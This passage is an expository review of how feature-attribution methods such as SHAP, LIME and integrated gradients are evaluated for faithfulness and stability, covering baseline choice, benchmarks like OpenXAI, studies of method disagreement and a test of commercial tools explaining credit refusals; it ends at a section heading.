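Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Back to the Baseline* by generating more than 20,000 explanations for image classifiers, 14,000 for a ResNet50 network and 6,000 for a vision transformer. For the ResNet50, they computed deletion and insertion scores with 11 baselines, including black pixels, average colors, random noise and shuffled patches of the same picture. For both models, the ranking of explanation methods by deletion score changed substantially with the baseline. The rankings still changed when they subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed.

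They also proved that the problem arises even in linear models. For example, a credit score might add 3 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each €1,000 of debt. If an applicant has one missed payment and €4,000 of debt, and the baseline is zero, removing the debt lowers the score by 4 points and removing the missed payment lowers it by 3, so debt should rank first. Gradient times input and integrated gradients produce this order. If the test instead lowers each feature by half a unit (half a missed payment or €500 of debt), the score falls by 1.5 points for the missed payment and 0.5 for the debt, so the missed payment should rank first. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad produce that order.

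Picard and colleagues' version of the second case has a sign error. It adds noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, which raises the score on average, so the reverse order would get the best deletion score. Subtracting the noise gives the result they state. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the best order depends only on the model's weights, while under the zero baseline it also depends on the applicant's values.

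The proof applies equally to credit data and images, but the experiments used only images, so they don't show how often changing the baseline would reverse a ranking of methods on loan applications.

### Unrealistic inputs

In the same experiments, the insertion rankings for the ResNet50 stayed much steadier than the deletion rankings. Picard and colleagues found a reason for this that makes insertion look less safe than its steadiness suggests. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by their distance from the nearest training image inside the network, while most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. Insertion begins with an image made entirely of baseline, so a method does well if the first pixels it restores quickly turn the image back into something the model recognizes.

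Deleting features from a loan application can also produce an applicant unlike any real customer, such as someone with no bank accounts and a total balance of €9,000. If the model's output jumps for such an applicant, the jump will count in the score as evidence that the number of accounts mattered. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a model's unreliable output on unrealistic inputs can account for all of a method's apparent faithfulness.

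Filling a deleted region with realistic content can restore the evidence that the deletion was meant to remove. For the classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow, software that fills the region with a plausible background would add more snow, so the classifier would lose no useful information. Picard and colleagues found that the more information an existing baseline, or replacement content, removed, the stranger the images became. They propose generating a baseline image for each model that produces almost no activity in the model's second-to-last layer. This gave a better trade-off than the other baselines, though the search for such an image may not find the best one.

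Hooker and colleagues' own solution, remove and retrain, deletes the top-ranked features from all the training data and trains a new model. If the explanations were right, the new model should lose much more accuracy than one trained with randomly chosen features deleted instead. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it takes a lot of computation. Dembinsky and colleagues object that retraining can change the model in uncontrolled ways. This is a serious problem for a lender, which has to explain the model that refused the applicant rather than a replacement trained afterwards.

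### Other measures of faithfulness

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency score a set R of top features instead of the whole ranking. DeYoung and colleagues devised them for text classifiers.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's output depends on the features in R. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means that R alone gives nearly the same output. In the credit model, with one feature in R and a baseline of zero, card use scores 0.35 for comprehensiveness and 0.25 for sufficiency, while the missed payment scores 0.25 and 0.35. With only two features, the measures must agree, because removing one feature is the same as keeping only the other, but they can conflict when there are more.

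The prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) normally add random noise to a feature instead of deleting it:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ has noise on the top k features

PGU = the same average, where x′ has noise on all the other features

*Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (2024), a study of a model that detects cerebral palsy, explains that a good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and k is 1, an explanation that ranks card use first has a PGI of 0.028 and a PGU of 0.020, while one that ranks the missed payment first has a PGI of 0.020 and a PGU of 0.028. Ranking card use first also scores better at this lender because neither measure uses population averages. Deletion, which used those averages, put the missed payment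 first.

The formula also takes the absolute value of the change in output, so a rise counts as much as a fall. A high income that kept the applicant's risk down would therefore count as important. That is useful to a developer who wants to know what the model responds to, but a high income would not explain a refusal.

Infidelity tests the size of the figures as well as their order. The software changes the input by some amount I and compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

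infidelity = average of (φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here φ · I is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature. A lower score is better, but the score depends on which changes the evaluator tries. The last row of this table shows a made-up explanation for comparison.

| Explanation (M, U) | Remove one feature at a time | Remove both together | All three changes, equally often |
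|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: 0.25, 0.35 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0075 |
| Shapley value: 0.175, 0.275 | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0038 |
| 0.20, 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Ablation scores perfectly if the test removes single features, and the Shapley value scores perfectly if the test removes both together. If the test includes all three changes, the made-up figures of 0.20 and 0.30 score best. LIME would produce these figures with a kernel width of about 1.2 because it solves a least-squares problem, and Sarpong and Commey note that the explanation with the lowest infidelity is always the solution to a problem of that kind. A method that comes close to minimizing a score will do well on it. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactual methods, which often optimize for the qualities that researchers later grade them on.

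### Why two faithfulness scores can disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three explanations in a constructed example with four features, here called A to D, and a model that gives the case a score of 20. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on each explanation's top two features.

| Figures for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
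|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. Removing A alone lowers the model's score by 12, removing B alone lowers it by 3, and so on, so the first explanation exactly predicts the effect of each individual removal. But A and B alone give a score of only 1, while B and C give 7, so the second explanation is the most sufficient. Removing C and D leaves A and B, which lowers the score from 20 to 1, so the third explanation is the most comprehensive. The example proves only that such reversals are possible. As evidence that they occur in practice, Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly and that the method one measure ranks highest often comes last on another.

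Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures conflict because explanations are ambiguous. "A and B" could mean that the model needed A and B, or that A and B were enough. They rewrote eight existing measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to try, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. The measures differed in these choices, not in how accurately they capture one shared quantity. Better measurement therefore wouldn't make them agree, and the evaluator has to choose the one that suits the intended use.

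Shanklin and colleagues propose looking at an explanation's form, what it has to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves. Their test case is the adverse action notice, in which a United States lender must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by Shapley values, measured against an approved reference profile. In their example, the reference is an applicant at the favorable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead for a reference just above the approval line, because the notice should show where the application fell short and the official guidance lists comparison with barely successful applicants as one acceptable method.

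This narrows the choice of baseline but may not settle it. In the credit example, the approved profile nearest the threshold of 0.30 has high card use, no missed payment and a risk of 0.25. Comparing the man with that profile attributes his higher risk entirely to his missed payment. If he is instead compared with an approved applicant who has a missed payment and low card use, the difference is attributed entirely to card use, which is the only one of the two factors he can change.

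Joint effects are even harder to handle. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to the credit history and the card use, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the total by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the card use figure was a mistake in the lender's records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking features by individual removal would fix this case but, like ablation, would miss a penalty that either of two problems can trigger. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, so their approach gives an evaluator good reasons for some choices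 but no formula for all of them.

### Agreement and length

When researchers know the correct explanation, as in tests on artificial data, they can measure how closely a method matches it. Suppose the correct order of importance is income, card use, missed payment, debt, and a method returns card use, missed payment, income, debt. Agarwal and colleagues include several ways of comparing the two lists:

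| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 1/2 for k = 2 |
| Rank agreement | Features in the same position in both top-k lists, divided by k | 0 for k = 2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order, divided by all pairs | 4/6 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6 Σ(difference in rank)² / (d(d² − 1)) | 0.4 |

Sign agreement is like feature agreement but also requires both explanations to give the feature the same direction of effect. A method gets no credit for showing that income raised the risk if income actually lowered it. The same method can score passably on one metric and very poorly on another, so a study that reports only one leaves out a lot.

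The formulas can also compare two methods when the correct ranking is unknown. Krishna and colleagues did this with six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey. If there is a single correct ranking, a low correlation shows that at least one of the two methods' rankings is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both methods can make the same mistake.

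Some studies take human judgment as the correct answer, for example by asking doctors to mark the relevant part of a scan. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this tends to measure plausibility. If the model based its diagnosis on a label in the corner of the image, a faithful explanation would highlight the label and score poorly.

Sparsity counts the features to which an explanation assigns a nonzero value, and fewer is better. Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed a measure of an explanation's size. Short explanations are easier to read, but they can score well while omitting something important. If a loan applicant would have been approved without a missed payment, an explanation that lists only his card use still scores better than one that lists both his card use and the missed payment. LIME's sparsity often reflects only the maximum number of features that its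 user has set.

### Stability

Relative input stability compares the explanation of a case with the explanations of slightly altered copies, x′, that get the same decision:

relative input stability = largest value of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ ÷ ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Relative input stability divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the input, so a low value is good. Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's output instead. This is fairer where the output changes abruptly, since a faithful explanation has to change there too.

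Suppose the applicant's card use falls from 1 to 0.9. The gradient for the missed payment drops from 0.25 to 0.235 and the gradient for card use stays at 0.35, for a ratio of 0.6. With integrated gradients, the missed payment figure drops from 0.175 to 0.1675 and the card use figure from 0.275 to 0.2475, for a ratio of about 1.1. The plain gradient looks more stable, but the integrated gradients figure for card use fell by 10% because card use fell by 10%, as a measure of its contribution should.

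A bank could get a perfect stability score by sending every refused applicant the same explanation, because the numerator is always zero if the figures never change. Stability therefore proves little unless the explanation is also faithful. Greater stability doesn't always reduce faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey describe a result by Yeh and colleagues that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no less faithful by the infidelity measure.

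In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measured how much random sampling changes an explanation from run to run. They ran LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual method DiCE 50 times per case, on 50 cases from each of four datasets. They checked how far down the ranking the order of features was reliable, meaning that the scores for different features hardly overlapped between runs. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every case in two of the datasets, and on 74% and 96% of cases in the others. In the first two datasets, SHAP used a large enough sample to give practically the same scores each time. That is useful to a lender that needs reproducible records, but an error in the method would also repeat from run to run.

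### Random explanations as a control

A score means little unless the reader knows what a random explanation would get. If a model has ten features and a method lists five, a random list will contain half of the true top five on average, so a feature agreement of 0.5 is no better than chance. For most other scores, the chance level is harder to calculate, and researchers have to measure it by running random explanations through the same test. On home-loan data, Agarwal and colleagues recorded a PGI of 0.039 for random explanations and 0.076 for the best methods, so a score of 0.045 would be only slightly better than chance.

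Conti and colleagues also included a random order of features as a control. For the random forest, DiCE's order was no more reliable than the random one in 96% of cases from one dataset and 82% from another, which a ranking of the three methods alone would not have shown.

In a related check, researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and run the same explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have been describing what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting pixels, failed this test. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can pass and still be uninformative.

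### Steps of a sound comparison

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting, the practical advice of Dembinsky and colleagues and the argument of Shanklin and colleagues together suggest this order of work:

1. Decide who will use the explanation and what it claims about the model. A list of reasons for a refused applicant needs a different test from a tool for finding bugs.
2. Have all the methods explain the same output of the same model, for the same cases and with the same definition of a feature.
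3. Give the methods the same baseline and the same treatment of absent features wherever possible. If a method needs different settings, say so.
4. Run any method that uses random samples several times. Add samples until the figures settle, and report how much they still vary.
5. Choose a faithfulness score that tests the claim from step 1, and add a second that works differently. Check whether any of the methods was built to minimize either score.
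6. Repeat the test with other defensible baselines. Look at some of the altered inputs to see whether such a case could exist. If the winner changes with the baseline, that is a finding and belongs in the report.
7. Put random explanations through every test, and run each method on a model with random weights.
8. Report faithfulness, stability and length separately. Researchers have no agreed way to combine them, and a single grade could let a very stable method make up for being wrong.
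9. If people will make decisions with the explanations, follow up with an application-grounded test, because none of these scores measures whether the decisions improve.

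## Public benchmarks on credit, income and criminal justice data

A public benchmark runs several explanation methods through the same tests on data that anyone can download. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues released OpenXAI, with what they describe as the first public leaderboards for explanation methods. OpenXAI compares LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, with random explanations as a control. For each dataset, it applies these methods to a logistic regression, which has one coefficient per feature, and a small neural network.

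| Dataset | What the model predicts | Cases | Features | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 20 | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| HELOC | Repayment of a home-equity credit line | 9,871 | 23 | 72.4% | 73.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Financial distress within two years | 102,209 | 10 | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 45,222 | 13 | 83.3% | 84.6% |
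| COMPAS | Bail or no bail | 6,172 | 7 | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Pima | Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 69.5% | 77.9% |
| Framingham | Heart disease | 3,658 | 15 | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| Synthetic | An artificial label | 5,000 | 20 | 81.8% | 90.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues report averages over 1,000 test cases for each dataset. But they normally keep only a fifth of a real dataset for testing, which would leave 200 cases for German Credit and about 150 for Pima.

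### Why SHAP scored close to random

Feature agreement is the share of the truly most important features that a method also puts at the top of its list. These are the scores for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Plain and integrated gradients | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.195 | 0.149 |
| German Credit | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.140 | 0.197 |
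| COMPAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.311 | 0.209 |
| Framingham | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.475 | 0.168 |

SHAP barely beats random explanations on HELOC and does worse than them on Give Me Some Credit. OpenXAI scores explanations in this table against a ranking of the features by the size of their coefficients in the logistic regression. SHAP measures something else, so its low scores may not be a good reason for a lender to drop it.

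Suppose a model scores applicants as 0.6A + 0.1B, and one applicant is average on A and 8 units above average on B. A ranks higher by coefficient. SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, A gets 0.6 × 0 = 0 and B gets 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so B ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because the score responds more to a one-unit change in A, but only B makes this applicant's score differ from the average. OpenXAI would still mark SHAP's ranking as wrong.

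OpenXAI probably used zero as the baseline for SHAP, rather than the average. Agarwal and colleagues ran SHAP with Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, and list no baseline among their settings. According to Captum's documentation, *KernelShap* uses zero when no baseline is given. They had also rescaled the features so that zero was the lowest value in the data, so SHAP would have measured each applicant's distance from the lowest value. The scores fit this reading, because SHAP scores nearly the same as gradient times input, which also multiplies by the distance from zero. Both score 0.311 on COMPAS, and they score 0.172 and 0.171 on German Credit.

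The change of baseline matters for the applicant in the example. If the average is 5 units above the lowest value for A and 10 units above the lowest value for B, A gets 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and B gets 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so A comes first after all.

Integrated gradients got its perfect score because of another setting. Agarwal and colleagues switched off the method's final step, which multiplies each feature's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. Without that step, the attributions are proportional to the coefficients. With it, integrated gradients would have given the applicant in the example the same 0 and 0.8 as SHAP, and would have lost its perfect score for the same reason.

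### Whether PGI is an independent check

OpenXAI also reports PGI, the prediction gap on important features, which doesn't score explanations against the coefficients but favors them in the same way. In the example, adding OpenXAI's random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, moves the score by an average of 0.048 for A and 0.008 for B, regardless of how far the applicant is from the average on either. An explanation that ranks A first therefore always gets the better PGI. A logistic regression converts the score into a probability, which shrinks both effects by roughly the same factor and doesn't change their order.

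The neural networks have no coefficients to check explanations against, so their only faithfulness scores are PGI and its counterpart for unimportant features. On Adult Income, LIME gets a PGI of 0.230, SHAP 0.068 and random explanations 0.069. On German Credit, SHAP scores highest at 0.063, followed by LIME at 0.056 and random explanations at 0.030. SHAP therefore doesn't score low on every dataset, even in a test that rewards sensitivity to small changes.

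### The dispute over coefficients as ground truth

Agarwal and colleagues had a good reason to check explanations against the model's coefficients. Earlier benchmarks generated artificial data from known rules and tested whether explanations recovered those rules. Suppose income determines who repays, but postcode is closely correlated with income. A model trained on such data may rely on postcode and still be accurate. An explanation that identifies postcode as important would then describe the model correctly, but a benchmark based on the rule behind the data would score it as wrong. Coefficients avoid this problem because they are part of the model.

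The reference rankings are flawed because they are the same for every applicant. A method can get the highest possible score by giving every applicant that same ranking, which presents a global explanation as a local one.

The order of the coefficients also depends on the units. After OpenXAI's rescaling, a coefficient gives the effect of moving from the lowest value in the data to the highest. If most customers owe less than €20,000 but one owes €2 million, the coefficient for debt measures the effect over the whole €2 million, and debt may rank as the most important feature even for people who owe almost nothing.

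*TabSHAP* (2026), which explains a language model's predictions from tabular data, uses TreeSHAP as a "proxy ground truth" in tests that include Adult Income. A method that returns plain coefficients gets a perfect score from OpenXAI on that dataset but could score lower against TreeSHAP. The TreeSHAP values also come from a separate tree model, so a faithful explanation of the language model could differ from them simply because the two models make predictions differently.

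SHAP isn't a single standard either. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that researchers apply the Shapley value to models in several ways, which give very different results. They argue that the proof of the Shapley value's uniqueness is therefore no reason to trust any one version.

A linear model's coefficients are a reasonable standard for judging explanations if a developer wants to know which features the model is most sensitive to and the features are sensibly scaled, but they are a poor standard if the aim is to explain why the bank refused a particular person. OpenXAI's table shows that LIME recovers the slopes of a linear model well, as it was designed to do, but the table is not evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model.

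### Errors in an earlier set of results

An earlier version of the HELOC table gave feature agreement scores of 0.957 for plain gradients, 0.932 for LIME, 0.586 for SHAP and 0.498 for random explanations. SHAP and random explanations both scored much higher there than in the later version because the earlier one averaged over lists of every length up to all 23 features, and a long enough list contains most of the right features by chance.

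Two other results in that version can't be right. On sign agreement, which also checks whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, plain gradients scored only 0.469 and LIME scored 0.929. Agarwal and colleagues listed this as an advantage of LIME. In a logistic regression, a feature's gradient always has the same sign as its coefficient when both refer to the same output. The software may have explained the probability of repayment for some applicants and of default for others, which would reverse some of the signs. In the later tables for German Credit, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, plain gradients have perfect sign agreement and LIME scores slightly lower.

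The other problem is that PGI scores differed between methods that should have tied. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all ranked the features in the same order as the coefficients, and PGI depends only on which features come first, yet their scores were 0.131, 0.132 and 0.177. The three methods do tie in the later tables. The earlier text had named SmoothGrad the most faithful method overall. Anyone who chose a method from those first results would have relied on differences that came from the test software.

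### How often methods disagree, and what people do about it

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) begins with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare raw figures from different methods. They cared more about whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

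Krishna and colleagues then compared the six methods that OpenXAI later used. On tabular data they explained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree ensemble, leaving out the gradient methods for the trees. For the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more features. Random sampling can't explain much of the disagreement, because they increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, and for COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of its seven features.

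Among the gradient methods, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair computes slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by the applicant's values. In OpenXAI, integrated gradients behaved like the first pair because of the setting that removed the multiplication. The two studies, which share two authors, therefore tested different calculations under the name "integrated gradients".

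Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more on complex models because each gives a different wrong answer. That may partly explain it, but they also found disagreement on logistic regression. Methods can differ there without any of them being wrong, as in the example with A and B, so the rate of disagreement is not an error rate.

On images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions of a picture. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

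In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race and thought this could be a sign of biased data, which someone who chose the more natural-looking explanation could have missed.

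Of the 14 respondents in the study who said they had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, 12 (86%) either used personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but it shows that some working data scientists choose between explanations without any test.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. This could save a bank from choosing between two sets of reasons, but it changes the model rather than the explanation methods.

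### The 2026 benchmark on 32 datasets

OpenXAI covered only seven real datasets, and none of its models were tree ensembles. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) used 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. They trained a logistic regression and two tree ensembles (a random forest and XGBoost) on each dataset, and explained the predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and ablation.

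They grouped the trained models by F1, an accuracy score that accounts for false alarms and missed cases. The table gives the range of group averages for cases that all three models predicted correctly.

| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (low is good) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
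| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Ablation looks far better than the other two methods on the faithfulness estimate, but the comparison is nearly circular. This measure checks whether a feature's figure matches the change in the prediction when that feature is altered, and ablation's figures are exactly those changes. Pereira and colleagues recognize this and suggest selectivity as a fairer test, since it removes features cumulatively, in order of rank. The three methods are almost tied on selectivity.

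LIME is usually the most stable method under small changes in the 2026 benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, but it did poorly in OpenXAI's stability test on the COMPAS logistic regression. It scored 10.64 there, much closer to random explanations (13.11) than to integrated gradients (1.49), on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The two tests change the inputs by very different amounts. OpenXAI alters them by only about 0.00001 and divides by that change, so even slight sampling noise can greatly worsen a score. Pereira and colleagues make changes of between 0.01 and 0.05, which are closer to a real correction in an applicant's file.

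The reported sensitivity figures are inconsistent. For the most accurate group of models, LIME's average sensitivity is 0.374 and its maximum is 0.344. The largest change can't be smaller than the average change if both measures use the same altered copies, so the two runs must have differed somehow.

KernelSHAP was also at a disadvantage because Pereira and colleagues gave it only 200 samples per explanation. Krishna and colleagues had used 3,000 for German Credit after checking how many were needed for the figures to settle. 200 samples aren't enough to determine a separate figure for each of the 1,776 features. A lender with an XGBoost model would normally avoid this problem by using TreeSHAP, which the benchmark leaves out. The results are a good warning against running KernelSHAP with too few samples, but they don't show that Shapley values are inherently unstable.

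Pereira and colleagues also looked at cases that all three models got wrong. LIME's faithfulness was usually lower on these cases, although in the most accurate group of models it rose from 0.25 to 0.50. They selected at most five cases per class for each comparison, so one unusual case could have a large effect. They conclude more broadly that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on the accuracy of the model. The clearest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and how widely an explanation spreads its weight. But the highest possible value of that measure rises with the number of features, so some of the correlation comes from how the measure is defined.

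### Choosing a method by weighted scores

If no method scores best on every test, an organisation could decide which properties matter most and combine the scores accordingly. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) offers a tool for this. The user filters a list of 113 methods by data and model type, then enters test results for the remaining candidates and a weight for each criterion. The tool ranks the candidates with ten formulas and adds up the rankings.

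LIME scores best in the first demonstration, which concerns a model that detects hateful images. The scores come from 70 people aged 18 to 22, who rated explanations for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. TreeSHAP scores best in the second, which concerns a random forest that predicts diabetes and uses technical scores from an earlier study. Because only the first demonstration measured whether people liked the explanations, these results don't show that LIME is better for images and TreeSHAP for medicine.

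A third demonstration uses German Credit and combines 23 criteria. The tool automatically gives more weight to criteria on which the methods differ more and which overlap less with the other criteria. SHAP comes first with 29 points, ahead of LIME with 20. But when the developers change the weights and repeat the ranking 200 times, LIME comes first in 81.5% of the runs and SHAP in 15%. They conclude that LIME is the more robust choice.

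That conclusion is doubtful because they vary the weights by adding the same amount to all 23 and rescaling them to sum to one. The average weight is about 0.043, so adding 0.4 to each makes them nearly equal after rescaling, between 0.042 and 0.050. Subtracting 0.4 has a similar effect. Many of the 200 runs therefore repeat almost the same test, in which every criterion counts about equally. LIME does well under those weights, but a bank that cares mostly about faithfulness would need to test weights that reflect that priority.

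The automatic weights have a similar limitation. In the diabetes example, a criterion got a weight of zero if all the methods tied on it. That makes sense for choosing between the methods, but the tool would still have recommended one if all of them had been equally unfaithful.

### What small, old datasets can show

German Credit dates from the 1970s, Adult Income from the 1994 United States census, and Give Me Some Credit from a 2011 competition. Datasets this old can still provide a valid test of faithfulness, because an explanation either describes how the trained model reaches its predictions or doesn't. For the same reason, explanations of an inaccurate model can be faithful. On German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time, which is better than either OpenXAI model.

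The results are harder to apply to a deployed system. The COMPAS data that Krishna and colleagues used includes a feature recording whether the defendant reoffended within two years, which no court could know when deciding a case. Their models also learned to predict the risk score of an existing commercial tool rather than what defendants later did. A method's success on such a model gives little indication of how it would handle a bank's model with several hundred correlated features. The 32-dataset benchmark comes closer in size, but its public datasets can't reproduce a particular lender's customers, data errors or approval rules.

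OpenXAI's accuracy figures also give reason to doubt that most of these datasets need post hoc explanations. The logistic regression is more accurate than the neural network on German Credit, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, and it is less than two percentage points behind on HELOC, Adult Income and Framingham. Pima is the only real dataset on which the neural network has a large advantage. In most of these cases, a lender or court could use the logistic regression and read its calculation directly.

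Public benchmarks are most useful for finding faults. Because the data and code are open, other people can check whether a method beats random explanations, whether it used enough samples, and whether a surprising result comes from a software setting. The benchmarks are much less useful for choosing a method. Tests on models built like lenders' own have ranked SHAP above LIME, the opposite of OpenXAI's HELOC table. A bank could use OpenXAI's software with its own model and data, but it would first need to replace the coefficient ranking with a reference answer that fits the explanation it plans to give.

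## Commercial explanation tools tested on United States credit applicants

Many lenders buy explanation software instead of building it. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology, and researchers at Stanford's business school tested how well such software explains credit refusals. They ran several companies' tools on the same models and refused applicants, published first results in 2022 and updated them in July 2023. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial tools against American lending rules. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and the investment fund Flourish paid for the work.

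### Data, models and tools

One of the three national credit bureaus supplied records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of 50 million people. Blattner and colleagues picked about 650,000 of them who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They trained models on roughly half of this group to predict a serious card default or a bankruptcy within 24 months of opening the card. In the other half, about 15% of the people with a known outcome had defaulted.

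| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Simple neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |
| Complex neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The complex models are clearly more accurate here, unlike on most of the public benchmark datasets, so a lender has a reason to use one and explain it afterwards.

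Blattner and colleagues set the limit for approval at a predicted default risk of 10%. They drew a random sample of 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model put above it, and asked for four features that explained each refusal, since lenders usually give up to four reasons. Seven companies took part in the wider study (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI), and five of them supplied these reasons. The researchers added four open-source versions, which made nine sets of answers:

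- Four tools, three of them commercial, named the features with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the applicant's risk the most.
- Two tools, one of them commercial, named the features with the largest absolute SHAP values, whether they raised or lowered the risk.
- Three tools, one of them commercial, used LIME.

The published results don't identify the companies, so a lender can use them to choose a method but not a product.

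### Two tests without a known answer

Nobody knows the correct four reasons for these refusals, so Blattner and colleagues tested whether the reasons given had the consequences expected of correct ones.

The nearest-neighbour test finds the applicant who most closely matches a refused applicant on the four features the tool named. Suppose a tool explains a man's refusal by his missed payments, high card use, short credit history and many recent credit applications. His closest match has nearly the same record on those four features but may differ on the other 648. If the model accepts the match, something the tool didn't name must have mattered in his case. With a good tool, the model therefore accepts few of these matches. As a control, the researchers also matched applicants on four random features.

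This test can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is merely correlated with it. If the model relies on payments that were 60 days late but a tool names payments that were 30 days late, the look-alike will probably share both problems, so the tool will pass.

The perturbation test changes the four features and measures how far the predicted risk falls. It improves each numerical feature by one standard deviation, as long as the new value stays within the range in the data. In the main version, it also flips every yes-or-no feature, even when that hurts the applicant, and gives categorical features a random new value. A version that skipped harmful changes gave similar results.

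The perturbation test has two controls. One changes four random features, and the other replaces each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it. The second control is much harder to beat. A tool that pointed to roughly the right part of the credit file would easily beat random features, but to beat close correlates it would have to find the features the model responds to most.

### Results for the complex models

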